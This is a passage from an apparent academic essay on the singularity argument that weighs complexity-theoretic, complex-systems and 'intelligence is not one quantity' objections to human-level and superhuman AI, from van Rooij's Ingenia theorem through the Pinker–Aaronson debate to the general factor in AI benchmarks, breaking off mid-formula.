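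Each data point pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Situations are up to n digits long, so n measures how complex they are. Ingenia can repeatedly sample these pairs from a probability distribution, D, which describes how people behave. The program that Ingenia can store has a maximum length, K.

The task, which the authors call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within that limit that behaves approximately as people do. In each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s, out of all the possible behaviours B, counts as human-like. A program A that picked behaviours at random would be human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|, which is the chance level. Ingenia has to find, with non-negligible probability, a program that does better than this by a non-negligible margin ε(n):

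Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

"Non-negligible" means at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d, once n is large enough. This is a very weak requirement. For example, if each situation allows two behaviours, only one of them human-like, and n is 1,000, then a margin of 1/n over chance requires the program to be right only 50.1% of the time.

### NP-hardness and the proof

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time, meaning at most about n^c steps for an input of size n and some constant c. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP). Because Ingenia's method may use random samples, the proof needs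 the stronger assumption that no randomised polynomial-time method exists either (NP ⊄ BPP). Nobody has proved either assumption, as the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026).

The proof shows by reduction that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem already known to be intractable. Perfect-vs-Chance concerns a distribution of n-digit questions whose answers are 0 or 1. Either some efficient program of length at most k always gives the right answer, or no program of that length does more than negligibly better than guessing. The problem is to find out which. A 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara implies that no polynomial-time method can always tell the two cases apart.

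Now suppose that a tractable method, M, could solve AI-by-Learning. Anyone who had M could solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Run M on samples from the distribution, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples and record its accuracy.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program does noticeably better than guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

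If a perfect program exists, M has a non-negligible probability of finding a better-than-chance program on each run, so enough runs will produce one. If no program of the permitted length can do better than chance, M cannot find one. When n is 1,000, for example, M might produce a program that is right 50.1% of the time in the first case. In the second, for one choice of the constant in the problem, no program of the permitted length could be right more than about 50.00000003% of the time. Roughly ten million test samples would distinguish the two cases. This procedure takes polynomial time, which contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

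The Ingenia Theorem is therefore that, under the complexity assumption, every polynomial-time method for solving AI-by-Learning fails on at least one distribution D.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

van Rooij and colleagues draw much broader conclusions. They hold that any AI system built within the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and they call such systems "decoys". They also deny that engineers could avoid the problem by modelling language, reasoning and perception separately. If engineers could build the parts and join them tractably, they would have a tractable way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out. In a later article, van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, write that the sun will die out before machine learning creates human-level AI.

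One claim they dispute is that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that anyone who makes this claim must have a tractable procedure that provably finds such an AI. That may be a fair demand of someone who says that success is certain, but Chalmers's equivalence premise is only a prediction that people will build human-level AI unless something stops them. Engineers often have good reason to expect a method to work without being able to prove that it must.

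### Guerzhoy's objection

The proof has a gap, which Guerzhoy (2024) identified in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original proof, published this critique in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a polynomial-time process could sample from. The reduction requires this because it gives M the distributions of Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method could fail on those distributions and still learn human behaviour.

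To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with image recognition. The proof uses no facts about human behaviour, so the same reasoning would "prove" that learning to label photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, is intractable. Neural networks learned to do this well more than a decade ago. The reasoning would also "prove" that it is intractable to learn whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale, which is trivially easy.

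Some instances of a hard problem can be easy, so it is a mistake to infer that one instance is hard because the problem as a whole is. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true. Satisfiability is NP-complete (both in NP and NP-hard), but there is a fast method for formulas in which every clause contains only two variables. Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula. Human behaviour is similarly a particular distribution, and a highly structured one. For example, people's chess moves nearly always obey the rules.

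The paper describes its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, since it gives Ingenia perfect data and sets a low standard for success. Guerzhoy replies that these conditions make the task easier, but that requiring a method that can learn any distribution may make it much harder.

The restriction to distributions that a polynomial-time process could sample still allows many that look nothing like human behaviour, such as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their inputs in a way designed to be very hard to reverse. Guerzhoy notes that van Rooij has treated the restriction as significant, and it does rule out some distributions that no efficient brain could generate.

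A better proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. A proof might avoid this by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts this argument, because working memory is small and people need pen and paper for long calculations. Learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, but without them the task may be unnatural, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. A proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. For instance, convolutional networks learn from photographs easily because their design suits the structure of images, but they would do badly on arbitrary data.

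The objection invalidates the proof but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, does not show that human behaviour is learnable. van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without discussing the objection. In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy classifies their argument as one about learnability, because they accept that a computer could produce human-level language and deny only that it could learn to do so from a feasible amount of data. He finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments about language models reduce to this claim, and that none of them has a formal proof.

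### What people and AI systems already learn

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their theorem to language as well as to the mind as a whole, so we can test it against how children learn to speak. A child learns a language largely from samples of what other people say in different situations, and ends up speaking as they do. If this were intractable, no child could do it. A defender could correctly reply that children are born with brains already suited to language, but Ingenia is allowed to use any method, including one with the same head start.

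Van Rooij's earlier work suggests what to do about such a conflict. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argued that when a theory describes a human ability as the solution to an intractable problem, adding that people rely on heuristics, or mental shortcuts, does not help, and cognitive scientists should revise the theory instead. By the same standard, if AI-by-Learning is intractable and children learn to talk, the problem is probably a poor description of what a learner has to do.

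The head start came from evolution, which is also a physical process. Guerzhoy argues that if producing creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. A sceptic could accept the second option by appealing to Shulman and Bostrom's point about where observers find themselves. A sceptic could also object that evolution had no existing human behaviour to imitate. This is a good objection, but AI developers do not need exact imitations of people either, because they want capable machines.

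Present AI systems seem to meet the theorem's low standard. A random paragraph-length string of letters is almost certain to be gibberish, whereas language models answer questions sensibly most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that apparent human-likeness disappears under rigorous tests, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough. They say that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations, however much they improve. But a system can be wrong in that many situations and still be very accurate. About 10^30 situations can be described with 100 binary digits, and a system that erred in one in a million of them would be wrong in about 10^24.

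The definition concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so no finite test could strictly settle whether a system meets it. For the same reason, the theorem does not show how hard learning is for any particular n. Even a correct theorem about human behaviour might describe difficulties that become serious only in situations longer than anyone meets in a lifetime.

The theorem also concerns AI that acts like a person, while the singularity argument only requires AI that is at least as capable as one. In AI-by-Learning, a behaviour that no human would display counts as a failure even if it is better than anything a human would do. Mathematics provides a recent example of AI succeeding without a known human answer to imitate. After OpenAI announced that AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, *Autonomous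 disproofs of the Erdős unit distance conjecture with GPT-5.5 Pro* described an attempt to repeat the result with a model released almost a month before the announcement. The model had no web access and could not have seen a public disproof in its training data. It produced a correct or essentially correct disproof in all eight trials.

Searching for proofs is itself a task where the number of possibilities explodes. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* points out that a machine could in principle prove a theorem without learning any mathematics, by trying every possible proof. Training makes the search faster. According to the paper's main theorem, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the training data share with the solution. If the logarithm is to base 2, each shared bit can halve the search time, so 30 bits can make the search about a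 billion times faster. This explains how a trained system can do well on problems that would defeat blind search, provided they have something in common with the problems it was trained on.

There was a similar gap between theory and practice long before language models. van Rooij (2018) listed many problems in cognitive science that researchers had shown to be intractable, including assigning weights to the connections of a neural network, for which it cited a 1990 source. Engineers now routinely assign weights to enormous networks. The general problem is still hard, but they rarely need to solve it.

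### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do not rely on complexity theory. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) instead appeals to the mathematics of complex systems, and unlike van Rooij's group, Landgrebe and Smith do not grant the engineer perfect samples. They hold that, for language, "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". Rapaport reconstructs their argument, which in outline is:

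1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. Human-level AI is therefore impossible, and so is a singularity.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, for which Landgrebe and Smith give two main reasons. Complex systems are non-ergodic, which means that averaging their behaviour over space and time loses information about them. They are also non-Markovian, which means that what they do next depends on more than the last step or two. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no predictive model can fit the data such systems produce.

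Language models are evidence against a conclusion that strong. They predict text, which human brains produce, well enough to hold long conversations, and they take account of far more than the last word or two. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that these predictions are inexact, and that a machine that has to replace people in complex tasks needs exact ones. But they also call mastery of language "both a necessary and a sufficient condition for AGI", so the progress of language models is a particular problem for their argument.

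Rapaport questions whether anyone needs exactness, since people do not predict their surroundings exactly either. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars have the kind of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport answers that the cars need to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but that the number does not have to be zero.

He also attacks the second step. He defines emulating a system as doing what it does in the same way, perhaps down to the same algorithm and data structures, and simulating it as only producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Most AI researchers want only simulation. Even that may be too strict, since there is no generic human brain to copy and human intelligence covers a range, which a machine only has to get within. So the brain might be a complex system without that preventing a machine from thinking as well as a person by other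 means.

Another difficulty is that the book defines complex systems as those that people cannot model well enough for reliable technological predictions. This definition makes the fourth step true almost automatically, but Landgrebe and Smith would then have to show, for the first step, that human cognition is complex in this sense. Rapaport notes that a textbook they cite on the subject takes the opposite view and describes complex systems as algorithmic.

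Finally, Landgrebe and Smith survey the known kinds of mathematical model and infer that no model will work. Rapaport doubts that their survey is complete even for known mathematics. They count three types of logic that a computer can handle, and he easily names three more, including one that AI researchers at his and Smith's own university had studied for about 40 years. If the survey misses existing methods, it is a poor guide to what future methods could do.

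### Plotnitsky on the complexity of brains and evolution

Arkady Plotnitsky's objection is more modest. According to Chalmers, Plotnitsky suggested that the brain might be too complex for people to emulate soon, and that artificial evolution might also take too long if intelligence evolved only through a very complex process. This would undermine both of Chalmers's arguments for the equivalence premise.

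Chalmers answered that he had allowed centuries for this reason. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had suggested, in a report based on neurobiological evidence, that a sufficiently detailed emulation might be possible within decades. Chalmers was slightly sceptical of that, but saw little reason to think that the brain's intelligent processes were too complex to emulate within centuries. He admitted that his three-century timetable was a rough guess.

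Chalmers found evolution harder to deal with, because hundreds of millions of years of it involve far more complexity than the brain it produced. But nobody would have to repeat that history, since a quite different process could also produce an intelligent system. He had no conclusive argument that this would be feasible within centuries and said only that he would be surprised if it were not. This doubt was his other reason for giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

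More recent work supports part of Plotnitsky's worry. Ozkirli (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping*, argues that complexity barriers may limit attempts to map behaviour onto brain measurements. *Intractability in cognitive science further problems for mechanism* (2025) discusses a related theorem by Patricia Rich, van Rooij and two colleagues. They showed that inferring the cognitive processes behind people's behaviour is intractable, and in some versions uncomputable, even with complete and error-free data.

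These results would be serious obstacles if people had to understand the mind before building one. Igor Aleksander assumes that they do when he demands complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory later by experimenting on the copy. Machine learning and artificial evolution might not need the theory at all. The reply is more convincing for machine learning than for emulation. Someone who copies a brain without knowing which details matter has to copy more of them, which could make emulation much more expensive. The developers of today's AI models, by contrast, have made great progress without a complete theory of cognition.

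### Worst-case hardness and the cost of a good approximation

NP-hardness can imply little about how much computation a problem takes in practice. For example, it is NP-hard to divide parcels between two vans so that the heavier load is as light as possible. Five parcels can be divided in only 16 ways, but 100 can be divided in about 6 × 10^29. A computer that checked a billion of these every second would need about 20 trillion years to check them all.

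A simple rule avoids the search by taking the parcels from heaviest to lightest and putting each one in the van with the lighter load so far. If the parcels weigh 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2 kilograms, the rule produces loads of 7 and 5. The best division is 6 and 6, with the two heavier parcels in one van. The rule's heavier load is therefore one-sixth above the optimum, which is the largest excess possible with two vans. For 100 parcels, the rule requires only a sort and 100 placements.

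Finding an exact answer can also take little computation. If each of the 100 parcels weighs a whole number of kilograms up to 100, the total is at most 10,000 kilograms. A computer can take the parcels one by one, keep a list of the loads that are possible so far, and find the best division in about a million steps. The problem is NP-hard only because its definition also includes parcels whose weights have very many digits, which no delivery company has to deal with.

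Not every NP-hard problem can be approximated efficiently, however. AI-by-Learning in its general form cannot, since van Rooij and colleagues require only slightly better performance than chance and the problem is still intractable. Saying that an approximate human would be good enough therefore doesn't answer their argument. A better answer is that human behaviour may be one of the easier cases, like parcels with ordinary weights.

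Complexity theory provides little help in deciding whether building a human-level machine is intractable. Researchers do not know how to prove that a problem's typical cases are hard from the fact that its worst cases are. *Relativized Worlds Without Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP* shows that one common style of proof cannot do this for NP, at least for algorithms that may sometimes give up but must never answer wrongly. Even if researchers proved that typical cases are hard, human behaviour might not be a typical case.

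## Whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising

Some sceptics grant that a machine could match the human mind but think that "more intelligent than any human" has no clear meaning. The singularity argument treats intelligence as a quantity, like height, that can keep increasing. If intelligence is a collection of different abilities, there may be no scale that runs from mice through humans to superintelligence, and all three of Chalmers's premises assume such a scale. Most of these sceptics accept that machines will outdo people at many particular tasks.

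### Pinker's objection

The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker has made this objection repeatedly since 2018. In *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, he called intelligence "a contraption of gadgets", each a piece of software for pursuing some goal in some domain. People have gadgets for finding food, making friends and bringing up children, while computers may have gadgets for recognising faces or simulating the climate. Pinker thought it was a fallacy to see intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", and that it made no sense to ask when AI will exceed the human level.

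He gave a fuller argument in 2022, in a debate with Scott Aaronson about whether scaling language models would lead to general intelligence. Aaronson (2022), in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, published both sides. Pinker's argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment.
2. A strategy is therefore intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. A basketball play may be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and a good play under professional rules may be a bad one under college rules.
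3. Goals are neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so someone has to build them in. And no physical system knows everything about the world it inhabits.
4. So there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and there will be no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets".

The first three steps are reasonable, but the fourth does not follow. A reader of Aaronson's blog, Andrew Gauthier, pointed out that Pinker had confused a strategy with the system that produces it. A basketball player can learn both sets of rules and find good plays under each, and another player may do this better under both. Pinker's definition leaves open how many goals and environments a single system can handle.

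Aaronson admitted that he had no definition of superintelligence and offered an example instead. He described an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. He then added similar copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, who could all work together. Aaronson thought that people would have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what these AIs proposed, and that this was enough to call them superintelligent.

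Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein resisted quantum mechanics, and in politics he recommended a world government, which Pinker did not think anyone would call superintelligent advice just because it arrived in seconds. Pinker also argued that raw speed does little for a search that grows exponentially. If each extra binary digit in a theory's description doubles the number of candidates, a search that runs a thousand times faster can cover theories only about ten digits longer. (He added that science has to wait for experiments, which is an argument about how far intelligence can take a machine rather than about what intelligence is.)

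Aaronson's reply to the point about search is convincing, because the AI he imagines already has Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the space of theories before it is sped up. But the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a better objection in the comments. He argued that speeding up a mediocre physicist of 1910 would probably produce thousands of mediocre papers, and that such a physicist might have had as high an IQ as Einstein. Davis inferred that speed has little to do with genius, and that nobody can be confident how much more a faster Einstein would have discovered. Aaronson's example therefore shows that speed superintelligence is a coherent idea, but it is less informative about minds that are better than Einstein's.

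### From "meaningless" to "not physically realizable"

A month later Pinker denied that he was quibbling over a word. In his second statement, also published by Aaronson (2022, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*), he compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Anyone can define such powers and would recognise them, he argued, but that does not mean anybody has them or that athletes could get them by taking more steroids. Some machines will fly and others will see X-rays, each using its own technology. He called superintelligence incoherent in the sense of not being "physically realizable".

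Aaronson distinguished the claim that superintelligence is impossible from the claim that the idea is incoherent. He calls an idea coherent if people could recognise an example of it. By that standard a perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, while a square circle is incoherent. If superintelligence is like the perpetual motion machine, sceptics need to explain why it is physically impossible, as the laws of thermodynamics rule out perpetual motion. Pinker's remarks about the meaning of intelligence do not explain this. Aaronson also proposed a clearer target, a mind whose understanding exceeds von Neumann's by as much as von Neumann's exceeded an average person's.

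The Superman analogy is weaker for software than for bodies. A vehicle that has to fly, dive and carry heavy loads needs heavy parts for each job, and the parts for one job make it worse at the others. Programs interfere with one another much less. A computer can store both a chess program and a climate model, and a third program can choose which to run. So even if intelligence is a collection of specialized abilities, that doesn't prevent one machine from being better than people at every job.

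When the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate, Pinker declined and restated his case in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He wrote that any intelligent system is "a mechanism which is good at solving some problems ...", and complained that predictions of doom extrapolate a quantity of power from animals to people and then to a superintelligence that knows everything. He followed it in November with a much longer essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). A satirical commentary, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), summarizes his objection as "Smarter at what?" and reports that the November essay again calls intelligence a mechanism and not an elixir.

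### Kelly, Dennett and Gopnik on many kinds of mind

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence consists of many types of cognition that vary separately, and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. For example, a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which no human can do. Kelly also argued that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do each thing less well than a specialist.

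The philosopher Daniel Dennett worried that measures of intelligence are human-centred, giving high marks for what people happen to do well and none for abilities such as navigating by echoes. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, Arnold (2026) interviews another philosopher, Tim Crane, who finds the idea of intelligence problematic and thinks AI developers understand it too narrowly. In the essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". Brock concludes that, whatever intelligence turns out to be, nobody has justified the assumption that it comes in amounts.

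The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that there is any such thing as general intelligence, natural or artificial, because she thinks minds have several capacities that conflict with one another. Children are good at exploring, which means trying unlikely possibilities, while adults are good at exploiting, which means using what they already know to get results. Looking after others and teaching them require different abilities again.

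An experiment by Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and two colleagues (2014) illustrates the conflict. Four- and five-year-olds and adults watched a machine that lit up when someone placed certain objects on it. Some of them saw evidence that it needed a combination of two objects. They then had to work out which of a new set of objects made the machine light up, from evidence that fitted either a single cause or a combination. The children readily applied the unusual rule to the new objects, while the adults tended to go back to the more familiar assumption that one object was enough. The adults' greater knowledge and mental powers did not make them better at this problem.

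Gopnik's trade-off is real, but a machine may be able to avoid much of it. Developers can make a language model's answers more or less adventurous by changing its temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks less likely words. They can also have one copy propose strange ideas and another check them. People divide this work between ages and between individuals for similar reasons, and a research group can still be better at science than a child.

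### Comparing minds without a scale

Kelly is right that there may be no natural way to rank two minds with different strengths. Suppose a squirrel scores 9 out of 10 for remembering locations and 1 for language, while a person scores 4 and 8. Which of them is more intelligent depends on how much weight each ability gets. But a machine that scores 9 and 9 ties the squirrel at remembering locations and otherwise beats both, so it ranks first under any weighted average that gives some weight to each ability.

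"More intelligent than any human" has a clear meaning without a single scale of intelligence if it means that a machine is at least as good as the best human at each intellectual task and better at some. Economists and decision theorists call this relation dominance. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires a mind much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, is close to this, as is Good's.

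Dominance has two limits. It does not settle which is more intelligent when a machine is far better than people at ninety-five tasks and worse at five, which may be the situation for years. It also ranks systems without measuring the distance between them, so it can establish that one system is ahead of another but not that it is twice as intelligent, or 10% more so. Chalmers's definition of superintelligence, on which the machine is as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse, depends on such distances, and so does his proportionality thesis. The sceptics have found a real gap here, but it affects the amplification premise much more than the extension premise, which requires only that a machine surpass the most intelligent person.

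Pinker's complaint about human-centred benchmarks does not settle whether intelligence is one quantity that can keep rising. People who ask whether machines could take over science are asking only about the abilities that science requires. A machine does not need a bat's echolocation, for example, to design computer chips.

### Chollet on situations and Yudkowsky's reply

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain works only together with a body, an environment and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long, because human brains come with reflexes and expectations suited to human bodies. Children who grow up without human company do not develop normal human abilities. Chollet concluded that nobody could start an intelligence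 explosion by improving a brain alone, since the brain's surroundings would limit it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him nine days later in *A Reply to François Chollet on Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky accepted that brains need suitable inputs but denied that this makes them narrow. He argued that some problem-solvers cope with many more situations than others. Human brains, for example, did not evolve for spaceflight, yet people used them to reach the Moon.

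Experiments that placed chimpanzees in human environments also count against Chollet. Around 1950 the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home, and she learned to say about four words. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal anatomy for speech, but those that researchers taught to sign did not acquire anything like a full human language either. Human abilities require a human brain as well as a human environment. A better brain in the same environment may therefore achieve more, although Chollet could reply that at some point the environment becomes the main limit. An AI can at least share the human environment in the sense that it can learn from what people have written, use their software and talk to them.

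Chollet thought that situated intelligence could be measured. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had. He deliberately chose a human-centred range of tasks. This choice accommodates Dennett's worry, because the measure is not meant to cover minds in general. A machine could also score above every human on this measure if it learned new tasks from fewer examples.

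### The no-free-lunch theorems

Chollet, like many others who deny that intelligence can be general, also appealed to the no-free-lunch theorems. David Wolpert proved these theorems for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published similar ones for search in 1997. Roughly stated, the learning theorems show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on cases outside their training data.

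For example, three boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and a learner opens the first two and guesses the third. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. The rule "guess the same digit as in the second box" is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111 and wrong for the other four. The opposite rule is right for those other four. Every rule is right for four of the eight, because for each pair of digits in the first two boxes, the third box holds a 0 in one case and a 1 in the other.

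Now suppose that the boxes all match (000 or 111) 90% of the time. The first rule is then right at least 90% of the time and the opposite rule at most 10%. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes that all patterns are equally likely.

The actual world is very far from meeting that condition. There are 2^1,048,576 ways to answer yes or no to every string of 20 binary digits. Fewer than 2^1,001 of them have a description of 1,000 binary digits or less in any given language, so nearly all the possible patterns have no short description. But the real world has regularities, such as physical laws, grammar and people's habits, and a learner that exploits them can do better than its rivals on a huge variety of real problems. Yudkowsky made this point against Chollet, arguing that the theorems average over universes with no order in them, unlike our own.

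The theorems show that no learner is best at every conceivable problem and that every learner has to make assumptions. A sceptic can fairly use them to argue against a machine that solves any problem. But they apply to brains as well as machines, so if they ruled out a mind more generally capable than a human's, they would also rule out humans being more generally capable than earthworms.

In practice, a specialist often beats a generalist that has the same resources. A chess program running on a phone can beat people and many much larger language models. But a generalist can use a chess program, or write one, instead of playing chess itself.

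### LeCun and Hassabis on generality

Two leaders of the field had the same disagreement in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who had been Meta's chief AI scientist, said in a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He said people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but humans are highly specialised. They handle the physical world and other people well but are poor at chess. He thinks they seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they cannot solve.

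Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is general in the sense that its design could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He added that people had invented chess in the first place, along with science and jet airliners.

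LeCun responded with a counting argument. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is on or off, the eye can send the brain 2^1,000,000 different signals. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each signal, so there are 2 to the power 2^1,000,000 such tasks. LeCun estimated that about 3.2 × 10^15 bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so there are at most 2 to the power 3.2 × 10^15 different brains. Since the exponent for tasks has about 300,000 digits and the exponent for brains has only 16, brains can perform only a vanishingly small share of the possible tasks.

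The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the visual tasks it counts have no pattern, like most of the problems covered by the no-free-lunch theorems. Each would require a separate arbitrary answer for every image, and no machine that could fit in the universe could perform it. LeCun called the disagreement largely one of vocabulary. He has said for years that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, so his denial that intelligence is general is not an objection to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it.

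### Legg and Hutter's formal measure

Pinker wrote in 2022 that no logician had ever set out what general intelligence would consist of. Two AI researchers had tried. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. That is close to Pinker's own definition, except that it covers many environments at once. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they turned it into a formula for the intelligence of an agent π:

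Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

μ is an environment, which gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments count for more. An environment whose shortest program is 10 digits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 digits long has a weight of about one in a million.

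A coherent definition of general intelligence exists, and it ranks every possible agent on one scale. It avoids the no-free-lunch theorems because it does not treat all environments as equally likely. But the scale has serious defects when used for the singularity argument.

No computer can calculate the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. The score also depends on the programming language in which the descriptions are written. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that this dependence makes the ranking entirely subjective. AIXI, the theoretical agent that the formula ranks highest, behaves very badly under some choices of language. They also proved that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because for any two agents that behave differently, some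 environment rewards the first and punishes the second. A machine can therefore dominate people only over a set of tasks that someone has to specify.

Legg and Hutter's formula defines general intelligence precisely, but its weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot rise above 1. An agent that scores 0.6 can therefore never become twice as intelligent by this measure. The formula also does not measure how long an agent thinks, so Aaronson's fast Einstein would not score higher for being fast.

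### The general factor in people

Psychologists have a more practical reason to treat intelligence as one quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem unrelated. Charles Spearman found in 1904 that a single statistical factor, the general factor or g, could account for much of this pattern. Pinker has defended using g to study differences between people. The writer Sarah Constantin therefore asked why something like g could not continue well beyond the highest human level.

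Pinker replied that g is irrelevant to AI because it describes differences within the narrow human range and does not explain how minds work. He compared it to an overall rating for cars. A car with a powerful engine may also tend to have good suspension, but this does not explain how engines work or how to build a supervehicle. He also pointed out that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it had arrived in the 1970s. Short programs could already recall strings of digits far better than any person, and older AI programs could do well on vocabulary and analogy questions, but none of them could do much else.

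This is a strong reply, and the definition of IQ makes it stronger. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a score mostly shows how a person ranks against others. If scores follow a bell curve exactly, about one person in 76 billion has an IQ of 200, and far fewer people than that are alive. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning on this scale.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can also appear when there is no single underlying ability. Suppose the mind contains thousands of small, independent abilities, and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests will share about half of the abilities they use, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. A statistician would find a strong general factor, although none of the abilities is general. Pinker's gadgets could produce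 g in the same way.

Thomson's model also supports the other side. In a mind of this kind, adding or improving gadgets raises scores on every test, so the scores can rise together well past the human range even if intelligence isn't a single substance.

### General factors in animals and AI models

Scott Alexander addressed the argument about g in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, October 2026). He first claimed, without relying on a theory of intelligence, that OpenAI's language model GPT-6 is more intelligent than its 2020 predecessor GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He then argued that general factors are not unique to humans, citing research on rats, primates and birds as well as comparisons between AI models.

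The animal studies support him to varying degrees. Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) gave 56 mice five learning tasks and found one factor that accounted for 38% of the variation in their performance. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) compared 62 primate species on five measures, including tool use, innovation and social learning. Species that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others, but the researchers counted published reports of these behaviours rather than testing the animals. Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014), whom Alexander also cites, tested 36 species of mammals and birds on two self-control tasks, so their study provides little evidence about intelligence as a whole.

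For AI models, the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. David Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023) analysed the scores of 1,232 models on one public leaderboard and 88 on another. A single factor accounted for 85% of the variation, whereas the general factor in human test scores usually accounts for less than half.

How much a single factor explains depends on how closely the tests agree. If k tests all have the same correlation r with one another, the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation, accounts for a share of

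(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

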